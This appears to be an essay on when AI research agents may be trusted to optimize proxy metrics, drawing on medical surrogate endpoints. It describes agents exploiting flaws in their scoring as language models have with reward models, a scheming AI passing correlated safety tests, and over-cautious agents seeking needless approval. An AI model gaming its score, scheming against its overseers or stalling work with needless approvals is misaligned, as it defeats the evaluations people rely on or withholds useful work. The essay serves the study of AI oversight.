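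A biomarker can help an agent choose which compounds people should test next. Only a trial that measures how patients fare should decide whether patients take the drug, so the marker should stay under review even if it is as good as LDL cholesterol. The trials that support LDL tested a limited number of drugs, and an agent that searches a million molecules for the largest fall in LDL searches far harder than anyone did to find those drugs. A marker may also predict benefit well in one subgroup of patients but poorly in another, as *SurroPilot* (2026) notes.

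Newer surrogates are AI predictions. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) describes training a model on untreated patients to predict later health from measurements, then applying it to treated patients' measurements from before and after treatment. US regulators have already approved an AI tool for reading liver biopsies in trials. Accurate predictions for untreated patients show only an individual-level association, so each tool needs its own evidence from treatments. An agent that optimizes against such a model can also exploit its errors, as language models have done with reward models.

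### Little permission where agents would help most

Under these verdicts, agents can work alone on proofs but not on making powerful AI systems safe, which is arguably the more urgent task. Existing metrics are part of the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that most benchmarks for research agents reward finishing a task or getting an answer right, and only a minority test whether the research is sound or reproducible.

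The objection is right for now, but a better metric can change a verdict. Earlier benchmarks of open mathematical problems were limited to answers that a program could test, such as a particular graph. Adamczewski and Bloom could include general theorems because they asked for formal proofs. Agents can also do much of the validation of a metric, for example by running forty varied changes at full length, as long as people choose the changes. Even when people must review the results, an agent can do nearly all of the research and leave them to decide what to keep.

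*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar standard, which it calls justified delegation. Under this standard, a system would get only the tasks for which it can show that it is competent, stays within its authority, reveals side effects and can return to a safe state. Neither standard makes an exception for important work, because an urgent need doesn't make a score more accurate. Urgent need can justify taking more risk, as it did with the early HIV drugs, but trials could check the marker used for those drugs against deaths.

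### Alignment and the missing true outcome

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if the agents doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. In outline, their argument goes like this:

1. The research has to produce an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own.
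2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it isn't safe to put the system where it could do serious harm and see what happens.
3. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
4. They have to judge what the proxies imply and combine many results that may share the same flaws. People make systematic mistakes at both tasks, so some errors go unnoticed whoever does the research.
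5. Agents' errors are harder to catch. Training on human approval favors errors that people miss, and agents also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, they produce more work than people can review, and they may use arguments that people can't follow.
6. In most fields, later results expose such errors. Here, people may release a dangerous system first.
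7. Agents must therefore make these judgments well the first time, and human approval can't teach them to, because people approve some wrong answers.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters if tests share a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is scheming before any tests. A safe system passes all ten of its tests, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a system that passes all ten has a 0.02% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming system passes every one. A system that passes all ten then has a 2.5% chance of scheming, about a hundred times higher.

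Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. The other is scalable oversight, which includes methods that break a hard judgment into parts people can check. Some parts would still need difficult judgments, and existing methods have no good way to combine results that share flaws.

The seven criteria lead to the same conclusion, that an overall alignment score for a system that could do great harm should not be a target, because nobody can safely measure the outcome or run a confirmatory test. Review would not make the score safe to optimize, because the argument is that reviewers would miss the errors. If agents also design the metrics, a flaw in one metric affects all the research that optimizes it.

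The argument is less of an obstacle for narrower outcomes. Researchers can safely measure whether a current model obeys instructions hidden in a web page, and an agent can search for ways to prevent that. But it would be a mistake to treat the sum of many such results as a measurement of whether a much more capable system is scheming.

The argument also shows how undetected errors could arise, but not how common they are. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out, such as hiding errors in a set of papers and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch, or giving agents research problems that people solved only after the agents' training cutoff. Such tests would provide a track record for current systems, but using it to judge more capable ones would be like relying on a surrogate endpoint that had been tested only with a different kind of treatment.

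### Drugs do not look for flaws in a trial

The failure rate of surrogates in medicine is more likely to understate the danger from agents than to overstate it, because an agent can read its instructions, work out how it is scored and change its behavior in response. A drug company can choose a marker that makes its drug look better, but the drug's effects don't depend on which marker the trial uses.

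This is the most serious limit of the medical analogy, and it affects some criteria more than others. Medicine is a good guide to track records, side effects and confirmatory tests, but it is much less useful for deciding how hard an optimizer may search or how to protect the scoring from it. Those two criteria therefore rest mainly on experiments with AI. Medicine also has regulators who don't profit from a drug's approval, while the owner of an agent often also judges the metric.

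Other differences make agents easier to control than drugs. The owner can undo a change to a program, run the same case with and without the change, and repeat the experiment a thousand times. This makes confirmatory tests much easier to run. But an agent can still find a flaw in its score, so the owner needs the isolated scoring program even when changes are easy to undo.

### The cost of delay

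The drawbacks of strict rules can outweigh the harm they prevent. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls a system that refers every decision to a person "safe but unusable". The paper proposes measuring how often an agent asks for approval it doesn't need and how often review changes the result.

An owner can use such figures to loosen the rules gradually. If reviewers have rejected none of the last 300 changes of one kind, the true rejection rate is probably below 1%. If reviewers also catch the bad changes the owner plants, and the true outcome has improved as predicted, the owner can let the agent make that kind of change within limits. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) similarly proposes evaluating medical AI in stages, like the phases of a drug trial.

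Looser rules make it harder to notice when a metric stops working. A company that releases high-scoring changes without testing them on users doesn't learn how they turn out. It still tests changes with middling scores, but the metric may keep working for those after it has failed for high-scoring ones. Schultzberg proposes testing a random share of the changes that the rule would have released. Suppose a company tests 20 of them, expects one in ten to be useless or harmful, and stops the agent if it finds five or more that are. If each test gives a clear answer, the chance of a false alarm is 4%, and the chance of noticing that the true rate has risen to three in ten is 76%.
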